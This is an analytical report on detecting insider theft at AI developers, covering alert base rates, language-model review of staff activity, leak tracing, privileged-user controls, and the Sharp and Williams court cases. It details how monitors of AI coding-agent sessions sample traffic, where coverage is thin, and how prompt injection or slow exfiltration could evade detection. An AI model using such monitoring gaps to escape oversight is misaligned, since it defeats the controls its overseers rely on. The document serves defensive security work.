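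Google's researchers tested a related weakness by copying the volunteers' attacks into the training data as if they were normal work. Facade could still find some attacks when each appeared up to four times, or up to 16 times if analysts checked ten times as many events. With 256 copies of each attack, about one for every working day of a year, it did worse than chance.

A company can keep a second, fixed baseline, for example from six months earlier. The patient engineer would still score 10 against it, but so would an honest colleague whose job had grown over the same six months. The software would need up-to-date job records to tell the two apart.

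## Working out detection rates and false alarms

A behavioral score triggers an alert when it passes a threshold the company chooses. A lower threshold catches more thieves but flags more innocent people. Because theft is rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce many more false alerts than true ones.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff, and its software checks each person's activity once a week. That makes 260,000 person-weeks a year. Two employees steal material during the year, each over four weeks, so eight person-weeks involve theft. The software flags 80 percent of those weeks and 0.1 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with any others.

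The software produces 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 true alerts a year on average, and 0.001 × 259,992, or about 260, false ones. Its precision is therefore 6.4 / 266.4, or 2.4 percent. The table compares this with the precision at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| | 0.1% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts per year | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| False alerts per year | 260 | 2,600 |
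| Precision | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| False alerts for each true one | 41 | 406 |

The general formula is Bayes' rule. In words, the chance that an alert is real equals the rate of true alerts divided by the rate of all alerts. If T means that a week involves theft and A means that the software raises an alert, then:

P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) / [P(A | T) × P(T) + P(A | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is the base rate, the share of all weeks that involve theft. Here it is 8 in 260,000, or about 0.003 percent, so false alerts make up most of the denominator. Even if the software caught every week of theft, precision would rise only from 2.4 to 3 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent instead would raise precision to 20 percent.

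Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this argument to software that detects intrusions. Its example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real, even if the software caught every intrusion. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent. The anomaly detectors Axelsson reviewed had rates at least ten times higher.

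Those detectors are now very old, but Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, points out that the arithmetic still applies. It also still surprises people who build detectors. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models that look for malicious commands. The researchers found far more false positives than they had expected and later traced the problem to the base rate. They recommended accepting the extra alerts and having analysts sort through them, because a stricter model might miss real attacks.

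A stricter threshold can also delay detection. With the simulated insider data in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), raising the threshold of a conventional alert system increased precision from 35 to 46 percent, but the detection rate fell from 91 to 75 percent and the average time to detection tripled.

### Starting with a more suspicious group

Precision also depends on whom the software watches. In the example, the odds of theft in a given week are about 1 to 32,500. An alert is 800 times as likely in a week of theft as in an innocent one (80 percent against 0.1 percent), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 41. For a group of employees whose odds started at 1 to 99, the same alert would raise them to about 8 to 1.

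This helps explain why some security products report much higher precision, though neither of the following results measures how well a system finds thieves among staff. Customers judged 80 percent of 1,088 alerts correct in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), but that detector searches for outside attackers within incidents already under investigation. *ADR* (2026) covers a system that monitors employees' AI agents. After automated filtering, analysts labeled 34 percent of its alerts true, mostly for exposed credentials, and 49 percent false. The other 17 percent were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers.

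A developer might keep a closer watch on people who are about to leave. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) report in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* that more than half of 48 insiders who stole intellectual property took some of it within 30 days of leaving. They estimated, from a model fitted to 26 cases, that about 70 percent of thieves committed their last theft in their final 60 days on the job.

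If 500 of the 5,000 employees leave each year, their last eight weeks add up to 4,000 person-weeks. If 70 percent of the theft in the example happens in that period, the software would produce about 4.5 true alerts and 4 false ones during those weeks, a precision of 53 percent.

That is probably too optimistic, because people who are leaving often do unusual things for innocent reasons, such as collecting personal files or handing over projects. If the false-positive rate for this group were 1 percent, precision would be 10 percent. The company would also miss thieves who stay. Moore and colleagues studied only people who left before anyone discovered the theft, so their 70 percent figure doesn't apply to insiders in general.

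### When a second review helps

A second review can remove many false alerts. In the original example, if it keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and 5 percent of the false ones, about 5.8 true and 13 false alerts remain. Precision rises from 2.4 percent to about 31 percent.

This calculation assumes that the software and the reviewer make independent errors, so the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge an innocent week that the software flagged than any other innocent week. In practice, they may well make the same mistakes. The software might flag an engineer for opening 190 files while on call, and a reviewer who looks only at the number of files would find it suspicious too. If the reviewer keeps half of the false alerts instead of 5 percent, precision is only about 4 percent.

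The two stages can also miss the same thefts. If the reviewer keeps half of the true alerts and half of the false ones, precision stays at 2.4 percent and the company loses half of its real detections.

A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the software didn't use, such as the duty roster, the contents of the files or a manager's account of the work. Goldberg and colleagues combined PRODIGAL's detectors on the same principle. A company should also measure the reviewer's error rate on real alerts rather than on a random sample of innocent weeks, which would contain few hard cases.

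### Turning alerts into hours

Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, assume that an analyst spends 10 minutes on a low-severity alert, 30 on a medium one and 60 on a high one. There is no standard measure of analysts' effort, so they based these figures on their own experience and had senior practitioners review them. The table applies these times to a year of alerts in the example.

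| Alerts per year | 10 minutes each | 30 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266 (0.1% false-positive rate) | 44 hours | 133 hours | 266 hours |
| 2,606 (1% false-positive rate) | 434 hours | 1,303 hours | 2,606 hours |

Casoria and colleagues estimate that a mid-level analyst costs about $78 an hour. At that rate, the most expensive case costs about $203,000 a year. A quick first check reduces the work. Spending 10 minutes on each of 266 alerts and an hour on each of the 19 that remain after the second review takes about 63 hours.

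A company with 5,000 staff can easily check five alerts a week, even if nearly all of them are false. The workload would probably be higher, because an analyst who has to consult a manager or a lawyer may need much more than an hour per alert, and a company runs many detection rules. Twenty rules that each wrongly flag 0.1 percent of staff per week could produce 5,200 false alerts a year.

Keeping analysts attentive may be harder than paying for their time. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm if half of its warnings are false. When Axelsson wrote, no one had run such experiments on people who monitor computer systems. But an analyst who has closed 40 false alerts in a row may well dismiss a real one that follows.

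### Rates per week, per thief and per person

The software in the example detects 80 percent of the weeks in which someone steals, but it can detect a higher percentage of thieves because some steal in more than one week. If each week's result is independent, a thief who is active for four weeks has a 0.2⁴ (0.16 percent) chance of never triggering an alert, so the software flags about 99.8 percent of such thieves at least once.

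But results for the same person are often correlated from week to week. If one thief in five uses a method that the software can't detect, the software could catch the other four every week, for a weekly detection rate of 80 percent, but it would still catch only 80 percent of thieves no matter how many weeks it ran.

Working slowly also helps a thief. Someone who spreads the theft over 20 weeks, with a 5 percent chance of detection in each, has a 36 percent chance of never raising an alert. If the first alert comes in the last week, most of the material may already be gone.

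False alerts build up in the same way. With a false alert rate of 0.1 percent a week, about 5 percent of innocent staff would face at least one false alert in a year, again assuming independent weeks. At 1 percent a week, 41 percent would, or about 2,000 people.

A false-positive rate also means little unless the company specifies its unit, such as actions or weeks. If software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of actions instead of 0.1 percent of weeks, it would produce about 5,000 false alerts a day at a company with 5,000 employees who each took 1,000 actions a day, as PRODIGAL's did.

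### Why accuracy and AUC mislead

Accuracy is as uninformative here as it was on the CERT data. The software in the example classifies 99.9 percent of weeks correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would be more accurate.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical lie-detector test of 10,000 US government employees, ten of them spies. It assumes an AUC of 0.90, which is higher than the polygraph is likely to achieve. If the examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. With a stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail and the test is more than 99.5 percent accurate, but eight of the ten spies pass. The AUC is 0.90 in both cases, so an agency can't use it to choose between the two thresholds.

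AUC is the average detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100 percent, but a company can tolerate only the lowest false-positive rates. A detector that finds no thieves until its false-positive rate reaches 1 percent, and then finds all of them, has an AUC of 0.99. Another detector finds half of the thieves with almost no false alerts, and its detection rate then rises steadily to 100 percent as its false-positive rate does. Its AUC is only 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent it would find about half of the thieves, while the first detector would find none.

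### How real incidents come to light

Case collections suggest that people expose many insiders whom tools miss. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Cappelli and colleagues (2013) examined 49 cases from CERT's database in which insiders used programming techniques. Other employees detected and reported these insiders more often than anyone else, while system failures accounted for 20 percent of detections. In most cases, investigators used logs to find out how far an attack had gone.

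Most of those insiders committed sabotage or fraud, which tends to leave visible damage. One contractor deleted software that was still in development, and the company noticed it was missing. Copying source code leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Moore and colleagues concluded from CERT's cases that organizations "regularly fail to detect" theft of intellectual property by insiders.

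The largest recent collection of cases covers fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyzes 2,402 cases. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, and employees provided 55 percent of the tips. Internal audits found another 15 percent of the cases, and management reviews found 13 percent. Surveillance and automated data monitoring each found 5 percent or less.

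The typical fraud went undetected for 12 months. The median was six months for frauds found by surveillance, seven for those found by automated monitoring and 24 for those the organization learned of from the police. Monitoring may shorten frauds, but it may also mainly find the kinds that are easiest to spot early. Unlike data theft, fraud usually leaves a trail in the accounts.

Recent breach reports don't show how long insider theft stays hidden. Organizations in a 2026 Ponemon Institute study took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, according to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*. That figure measures the time taken to stop an incident, not how long it went unnoticed. The security vendor DTEX sponsored the study, which also counts outsiders who use stolen credentials, as Ponemon (2026) explains in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of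 Insider Risks*. IBM's average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, reported in ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), covers breaches of every kind.

### The thefts that nobody finds

All of these collections leave out thefts that nobody discovered. Suppose ten employees steal from a company. Its software catches two, colleagues report three, and nobody notices the other five. From its records, the company would calculate that the software caught two of five thieves, or 40 percent, when the real figure is 20 percent. The recorded durations of thefts are also likely to be too short, because the longest thefts may still be going on.

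CERT's cases are even more selective, because they include only crimes that reached US courts. A company may settle a theft quietly or lack the evidence to prosecute.

A company would have too few thefts to measure its detection rate well, even if it knew about every one. If there were two thieves in a year and its software caught both, the apparent rate would be 100 percent, but software that detects only 30 percent of thieves would catch both 9 percent of the time. Staged thefts help because the testers know how many they staged.

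No AI developer appears to have published a detection rate for real human insiders. The nearest figure is the 20 to 27 percent from Google's exercise with Facade, at ten checks a day. Because the exercise had only 15 volunteers, the true rate for similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 50 percent.

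## Using language models to read staff communications and activity

A second review removes false alerts only if it draws on evidence the first lacked. Much of that evidence is in writing, for example in a duty roster, chat messages about a failed service or an email where a manager asks for a file. A language model can read such material far faster than an analyst. A company can use one to check alerts, trace a known leak or screen all its staff for signs of theft.

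Researchers have mostly tested these systems on invented employees. OpenAI reportedly uses a language model to search real staff messages for the source of leaks, but it has published no results. Anthropic has published figures for a review of real work sessions, but it checks those sessions for misbehavior by AI agents, not by the people using them.

### From scattered records to a case file

For the engineer who opens 190 files in one day while on call, a program first gathers the engineer's records for a set period, such as a week, from the logs, chat system, email and duty roster. It matches the engineer's different account names and sorts the entries by time.

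A model then summarizes the records, because a week of work can fill thousands of lines. *DMFI* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each day's log into short sentences giving the time, the device, the person's action, and the file, site or address involved. In one example, it reduces six log entries to two sentences. A summary can omit an important entry, so each sentence should link to the entries it came from.

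The next step is to flag suspicious activity. In the system that Alghamdi and colleagues tested, one model reads ten events at a time and gives 17 scores between 0 and 1 for things such as USB use or activity that doesn't fit the person's job. A second model reads the scores in order and flags the stretches that look malicious.

If the system flags someone, a model weighs the evidence on both sides. In the engineer's case, it might find that a service failed at 9:10 that morning, that the engineer was on the roster, and that 150 of the files belong to that service. It might also find that the other 40 files come from unrelated projects and that nothing in the messages explains them.

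The model then writes up the case and cites the records behind each statement. Flynt had models give a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat, along with the behavior they found, the supporting records, a recommended action and a level of confidence. A simple program can check that each cited record exists and that any quotation matches it. An analyst then opens the records, checks the model's interpretation and decides what to do. In this case, that might only mean asking the engineer about the 40 files.

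### Finding the source of a known leak

A language model can help a company narrow down who leaked its secrets to the press. Suppose a news article reveals three facts about an unreleased model at a company with 5,000 staff. A language model can search for each fact, even in documents that word it differently. It finds the first in a planning document that 400 people can open, the second in a budget open to 150, and the third in a chat channel with 60 members. Only 12 people have access to all three, and the logs show that five of them opened all three before the article came out.

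If the source is certainly one of those five and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 20 percent chance of being the source. If there is a 40 percent chance that the source heard the facts in conversation and isn't on the list, each person's chance drops to 12 percent. That is 600 times the 1 in 5,000 chance each employee had before the search, but each of the five is still much more likely to be innocent than guilty.

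In February 2026, Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, reported that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to catch leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the tool the text of a news article about internal operations. The tool can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It identifies files or channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources.

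The report relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way. No one has explained how this version of ChatGPT differs from the standard one. The Decoder noted, as a possible clue, that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal agent that lets employees analyze company data in plain language and draws on Slack messages and Google Docs.

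Some innocent people tend to come under suspicion repeatedly because an executive's assistant or a member of the security team, for example, may be able to open almost everything and so may be on the access list for nearly every leak. If one person was behind two leaks, investigators can narrow the suspects to the names on both lists, but if the leaks came from different people, this could eliminate both of them.

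The search also can't start until a leak becomes known. Journalists publish what sources give them, but a rival or foreign government that has obtained model weights has strong reason to keep the theft secret. The tool is therefore better suited to investigating press leaks than the theft of weights or code.

### Scanning everyone for a theft that nobody has noticed

Scanning the whole staff is much harder, because the company doesn't know whether anyone has taken anything. In the previous section's example, only 8 of 260,000 person-weeks involved theft, so nearly all alerts were false.

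*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested two models on logs in which malicious activity was rare. Claude Sonnet 3.7 generated 385 synthetic log entries, four of them malicious. Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the entries three times each. Both found all four malicious entries every time, but Sonnet also flagged 35 to 42 of the 381 innocent entries, and GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174. On a separate set with no malicious entries, Sonnet flagged 45 of 385 and GPT-4o flagged 177.

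Finding four out of four threats is weak evidence of a high detection rate, since a detector that finds half of all threats would find all four 6 percent of the time. At least one of the four, an attempt to open a command shell through an unapproved program, was also fairly obvious. Sonnet's false-positive rate may be lower partly because it had helped to write the entries.

The table compares these results with those of two studies that used the synthetic CERT data. Each row shows the best or average result, and the last row is for release 5.2.

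| Study and model | What the model classified | Share malicious | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelman and colleagues, Sonnet 3.7 | Single log entries | 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| Gelman and colleagues, GPT-4o | Single log entries | 1% | 100% | 44% | 2% |
| Alghamdi and colleagues, two small open models | Stretches of ten events | 46% | 94% | 86% | 49% |
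| Kong and colleagues, a fine-tuned model | One person's day | 20% | 94% | 1.1% | 94.5% |

Kong and colleagues' result looks by far the best. No employee appears in both their training data and their test data, a precaution many studies don't take. But one in five person-days in their data involved malicious activity. At a company with 5,000 staff who each work 260 days a year, two thieves who are active for 20 working days each would account for only 40 of 1.3 million person-days. With the same detection and false-positive rates, the system would produce about 38 true alerts and 14,300 false ones, a precision of 0.3 percent.

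Alghamdi and colleagues' system can be trained without examples of theft, which would be useful to a company that has never detected one. They didn't report a false-positive rate for their best version, but based on their other figures, it flagged about 86 percent of innocent stretches of activity. An alert was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely during malicious activity as during innocent activity. The system's F1 score was 64.1 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for a program that flagged every stretch.

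The paper's case for splitting the work between two models is also weaker than it looks. When a single model classified raw log entries directly, the best F1 score without examples was 31 percent. That figure isn't directly comparable with the two-stage system's score, because the single-model test scored individual entries and the two-stage system scored stretches of ten entries.

The CERT data is also a poor test of how well a model reads. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, a web page's content is "spy bait bait distort evade", and their model scores it as abnormal. A filter with a short list of words could do the same. Spotting a research secret in a friendly message between former colleagues is a very different task.

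All of these models are small or old by current standards, and a developer would probably get better results with its best model. None of the studies in the table used real staff records, and no one appears to have published a test of a developer's best model on such records.

### An innocent employee whose account someone else used

Flynt's benchmark, OrgForge-IT, is also synthetic but resembles modern office work more closely. It covers 51 days at an invented company and contains 2,904 records, including Slack messages, code reviews, emails and sign-ins. Of these, 106 relate to three problem employees: one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. The careless employee put a password or key in a code review. The main results exclude this employee because the first stage of the test looked for at least two warning signs.

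Ten models took the test, which scored two decisions separately. In the first, called triage, each model read a week of records at a time and chose whom to investigate. In the second, it examined the full records of those people and gave its verdicts.

Eight of the ten models picked the two remaining problem employees and one innocent colleague at the triage stage. Llama 3.3 also picked both problem employees, along with 39 innocent people. At the verdict stage, it cleared all but one of the 39, so its final score matched that of seven other models. A company that looked only at verdicts would miss the large difference in workload.

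The innocent colleague, Chris, had been the target of a phone scam. The malicious employee called Chris, and 17 minutes later someone used a one-time code to sign in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac on a home internet connection. Chris normally approved sign-ins by tapping a phone, and did so from the office that same day.

All ten models connected the call to the strange sign-in, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 concluded that Chris was the victim. They reasoned that the unfamiliar device and sign-in method didn't fit Chris's habits and that Chris's normal work had continued in the meantime. The other eight rated Chris suspicious or a likely threat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated Chris suspicious even though it noted the normal sign-ins, and DeepSeek's model gave the same rating even though it described Chris as a victim of social engineering.

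Stolen accounts are common enough that this mistake would matter at a real company. Flynt recommends that models compare an unusual session with the account holder's normal devices before blaming that person. A developer can require this comparison, so that every case file covers who was using the account before the verdict.

The test logs contained hints that real logs rarely include, which made the test easier in that respect than a real investigation. The record of the strange sign-in had a field showing that a phone call came before it, and the record of the malicious employee's last step in copying files included the date of the first step. The test also had only two people to find, which is too few to give a useful detection rate.

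### Anthropic's review of coding-agent sessions

The closest thing to a measured deployment is Anthropic's review of its employees' sessions with coding agents. The sessions contain employees' instructions as well as the agents' commands, so the review's figures give an idea of how many flags a language model produces when it reads real work at an AI developer.

In February 2026 the review covered more than 90 percent of Anthropic's employees. Some had opted out, for example because they used agents with customer data that needed privacy protections the monitor couldn't yet provide. For everyone else, Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10 percent of the agents' code edits and commands. It reviewed a higher share in total, because each check also covered the earlier actions in the session.

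These checks produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common kinds of false positive, and a tool based on the same model summarized the rest. A researcher then reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Reviewing every flag by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 1,670 hours a week, the work of more than 40 people.

Despite thousands of flags each week, neither the models nor Anthropic's employees found any action that would contribute significantly to the dangers the company was looking for.

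Anthropic also tested the first model on staged attacks. The model caught 91 percent of 187 subtle attacks, all 37 simple ones, 98 percent of another 46, and all five that researchers had edited into real sessions. But the company didn't test the filter that follows. If the filter kept 90 percent of the attacks the model caught, for example, the detection rate for subtle attacks would fall from 91 to 82 percent before human review.

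By August 2026, Anthropic was using two monitors with different sampling rates. One read only a model's output, and the other also read the request. The table lists the rates, which come from the digest *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent programs | Output | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
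| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the text that agent programs processed went through the second monitor at some point. People read about 50 sessions a week, up from 20 in February. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI all occurred in the traffic it checked at a rate of 0.2 percent. The company widened its coverage at the end of August, so these rates may be out of date.

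Anthropic has separate security monitoring on its servers and staff devices, which it says is aimed at outside attackers and "malicious human insiders". It has not published how many flags this monitoring raises or its detection rates.

### Reading everything cheaply

Language models are attractive mainly because they can take the meaning of a text into account. Suppose a researcher describes a secret training method in two sentences of an email to a friend at a rival company. The email contains no code, label or registered passage, and one short message won't raise the researcher's behavioral score. A language model with access to the company's own description of the method might identify it in the email. If a manager had approved sharing the method, the model might also find the message giving approval and prevent a false accusation.

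Language models are also cheaper than human readers. If 5,000 employees each write 100 messages of 40 words a day, they produce 20 million words daily. People reading at 250 words a minute would need about 1,300 hours to read them, a full day's work for more than 160 readers. The same messages come to about 27 million tokens, which a language model could read once for $27 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens.

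The low cost of using language models also removes a practical limit on surveillance. A company that has to pay people to read messages will probably reserve close reading for staff it already has reason to suspect. When reading costs almost nothing, the company can search everyone's messages every day, and the remaining drawbacks are false alerts and the effect on staff.

### Invented evidence, jokes and lawful dissent

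Language models sometimes make claims their sources don't support. In Flynt's test, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 each wrongly accused someone of snooping in another department's tickets, and Llama also wrongly accused someone of copying too many code repositories. If the model has to cite a record for every claim, a program can catch citations to records that don't exist. But the eight models that blamed Chris had real records to cite and drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a person also has to check the reasoning.

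Some models also made up their own names for behavior when Flynt gave them looser instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 23 labels that weren't on the official list. The labels described the behavior accurately, but the scoring program couldn't match them, and a company's case system might have the same problem. Giving the models a fixed list of terms largely solved the problem.

Jokes are harder for a model to interpret. An engineer who writes "I'm stealing this" under a colleague's code is probably complimenting it. Someone writing in a second language may sound blunt or hostile without meaning to, and a model may misread a dialect that was rare in its training data. None of the four studies measured whether messages from some groups of staff trigger more false alerts. A developer could test for this by having colleagues rewrite harmless messages in several dialects and comparing the scores.

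OrgForge-IT also shows how easily a detector can treat discontent as a threat. Tasha, the simulation's disgruntled employee, writes passive-aggressive messages, reads other departments' tickets and is active at odd hours. There is no direct sign that Tasha takes anything, but a model must flag Tasha to get full marks. The benchmark also counts the malicious employee's deliberately neutral messages as a warning sign. Under this standard, real employees could become suspects because they complain or because they stop complaining.

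Much of this behavior is lawful. US employees can generally discuss pay and working conditions with each other and report suspected crimes to the authorities. Someone who talks to a reporter about a company's safety practices may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, blowing the whistle or both, and a list of who had access to a document doesn't show which.

As a safeguard, a company can require evidence of an action, such as copying a file, before the system flags anyone, and give no weight to tone or opinion. It can also exclude messages to lawyers, regulators and internal safety channels from the system's review. The company would miss some early warnings, but there is little evidence that a model can predict theft from an employee's mood.

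Someone may also plant text in messages or documents to mislead the model, a form of prompt injection. This could cause the model to miss a theft or flag an innocent colleague. None of the four studies tested this. Alghamdi and colleagues' design offers some protection because the second model receives only scores, not the original text, although planted text could still distort the scores. It also helps to give the model no power to close cases or suspend accounts, and to have a person review any record that appears to contain instructions for the model.

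Most of these safeguards depend on a person making the final decision, and that person may accept a well-written accusation too readily or dismiss a real problem. For example, when Anthropic used automated monitors to look for faults in the simulated tasks its models train on, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A company can reduce both kinds of error by having analysts read the original records before the model's verdict and by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows.

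The monitoring system also needs protection, because a tool that can search every document, Slack message and email for a particular secret would help a thief as much as it helps the company find a leaker. The company should therefore limit who can use the tool and log every search. Someone outside the security team should review those searches, since security staff have the most access to the tool.

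## Watching administrators, security staff and senior executives

Most monitoring relies on the honesty of the people who run it. An administrator can change what a system logs, and an executive can end an investigation into the logs. Security specialists use the term "privileged user" for anyone whose account can change systems, permissions or logs.

The two cases below come from US court records, and neither happened at an AI developer.

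### Why they are hard to watch

An administrator's normal work includes creating accounts, opening other people's files to repair them and turning off security software that has crashed a server. The same actions by a researcher would raise an alert, so a company may exempt administrators from the rules to avoid constant false alarms. Behavioral scoring, which compares people with their peers, is also less useful for administrators and senior executives because they have few or no peers in the company. There may be only four people who administer the log platform, for example, and there is only one chief executive.

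Security staff know which behavior triggers an alert and which exceptions the company has granted. An analyst who steals data may be able to check whether a case into the theft is open, and perhaps close it.

Senior executives may have no technical privileges and may not need any. They can ask an administrator for access, and employees routinely carry out executives' requests without asking why. Executives can also narrow an inquiry or dismiss the person running it.

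Each remedy in the table constrains some of these people and leaves others free.

| Remedy | Whom it mainly constrains | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs copied to a separate system | Administrators of the original system | Administrators of the second system |
| Recorded administrator sessions | Administrators who sign in through the recording system | Anyone who can edit the recordings |
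| Alarms on changes to monitoring | Administrators, and analysts who grant exceptions | The people who receive the alarms |
| A separate team that reviews security staff | Analysts, security engineers and their managers | An executive who controls the team's budget |
| Emergency access with a later review | Engineers on call | A reviewer who approves everything |
| A reporting line to the board | Senior executives | Directors who defer to the executive |

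### One shortened log, layer by layer

Suppose a company logs who reads its model weights and keeps the logs for 365 days. An administrator copies some weights on March 3. On March 12, the administrator cuts the retention period to seven days, citing lower storage costs. That night the log platform deletes everything from before March 5, including the record of the copying.

If the company also sends its logs to a second system that the administrator can't change, the March 3 entry survives there, but that copy only helps an investigator who already has a reason to look. Chained fingerprints, which reveal tampering, may not help in this case, because any log that deletes old entries on schedule will be missing its beginning.

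A recording of the administrator's session would show who changed the setting, when, and from what value. Companies usually record sessions by having administrators connect through a gateway that captures their commands or screens. Twenty administrators who each work this way for three hours a day produce 60 hours of recordings, so reviewers have to search the commands and watch only selected sessions. The recordings can also contain passwords and customer data, which makes them worth stealing.

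An alarm should go off whenever anyone shortens a retention period, disconnects a log source or excludes a folder. This would bring the shortened log to someone's attention. These changes are much rarer than file downloads, so a company can check them all. Checking 200 a year at half an hour each would take 100 hours. The company could also delay any cut to a retention period by two weeks, so that a reviewer can reverse it before the platform deletes anything. Alternatively, it could require a second person to approve the cut, as Anthropic does for access to weights.

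When an administrator cuts back the records of who read the model weights, an alarm is of little use if it goes to the administrator's close colleagues, who may accept that the change was meant to reduce storage costs. A separate team, for example in internal audit, is more likely to ask how much money the change saved. These records take up little space, so the saving would be almost nothing. The same team can review cases that security analysts closed and the analysts' searches of employees' messages. It needs read-only access to the security team's records.

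The administrator might instead have made the change during an outage, using an emergency account. Many companies keep such an account for times when the normal approval process is too slow or has failed. Using it raises an alarm, and someone reviews what happened, ideally by the next working day. The reviewer would ask what a retention period had to do with the outage and why nobody restored it afterwards. The review can't prevent a theft, and if engineers use the account every week, reviewers may stop asking such questions.

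Finally, the administrator might say that the chief technology officer ordered the change. An audit team that reports to that officer would then have to investigate its own boss. The inquiry can continue if the team's head can take the case directly to the board and executives can't dismiss that person without the board's consent. But directors meet only a few times a year and depend on staff to bring them such cases.

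### Nickolas Sharp joined the response to his own theft

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, which makes wireless networking equipment, and had access to credentials for its Amazon cloud and GitHub servers. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he altered log retention policies to hide the downloads. He also changed the names of session files to make coworkers look responsible.

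In January 2021, while working on the team repairing the damage, Sharp sent the company an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. When the company refused to pay, he published some of the files.

Sharp hid his home IP address behind a VPN, a service that routes a user's traffic through its own servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty* explains that an internet outage at his home exposed the address while he was taking the data, and this seems to have given him away. A record of the address survived, so Sharp evidently hadn't destroyed every log. If the company had kept copies of its logs that he couldn't alter, the evidence would have depended less on luck.

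An alarm on changes to log retention would probably have helped most. It could have warned the company that someone with administrative access was hiding something, perhaps weeks before the ransom note arrived. It might not have identified Sharp, though, if several people shared the credentials he used. Session recordings would have helped only if the company had stored them where he couldn't rename them.

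The company could also have kept everyone with access to the stolen data off the response team until someone had checked their activity. This rule excludes people who often know the systems best, but an investigator can still interview them as witnesses without showing them the evidence.

FBI agents searched Sharp's home in March 2021. Days later he posed as a whistleblower and planted false news stories about the breach. The company's shares then fell about 20 percent, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison in May 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reports that the judge rejected his claim that the scheme had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill". A company can check such a claim in minutes if it requires written approval before any drill.

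### Peter Williams oversaw the leak inquiry

Peter Williams, who stole parts of hacking tools from his employer, had authority over the person looking for the thief. He worked for L3Harris Trenchant, an American defense contractor's unit that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies, and became its general manager in October 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight components of these tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, which cost his employer $35 million.

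Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on court papers, reports that Williams had "super user" access and could view all activity, logs and data on that network. He copied the code to a portable drive. He earned more than $775,000 in 2024 alone, but high pay didn't deter him.

In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee the investigator. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet.

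In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer during a video call, and the company later fired the developer. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits, which are tools that take advantage of flaws in the browser. He denies it and says he worked only on iPhone exploits. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's crimes. It is less clear whether Williams deliberately shifted the blame. The court documents don't address this, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

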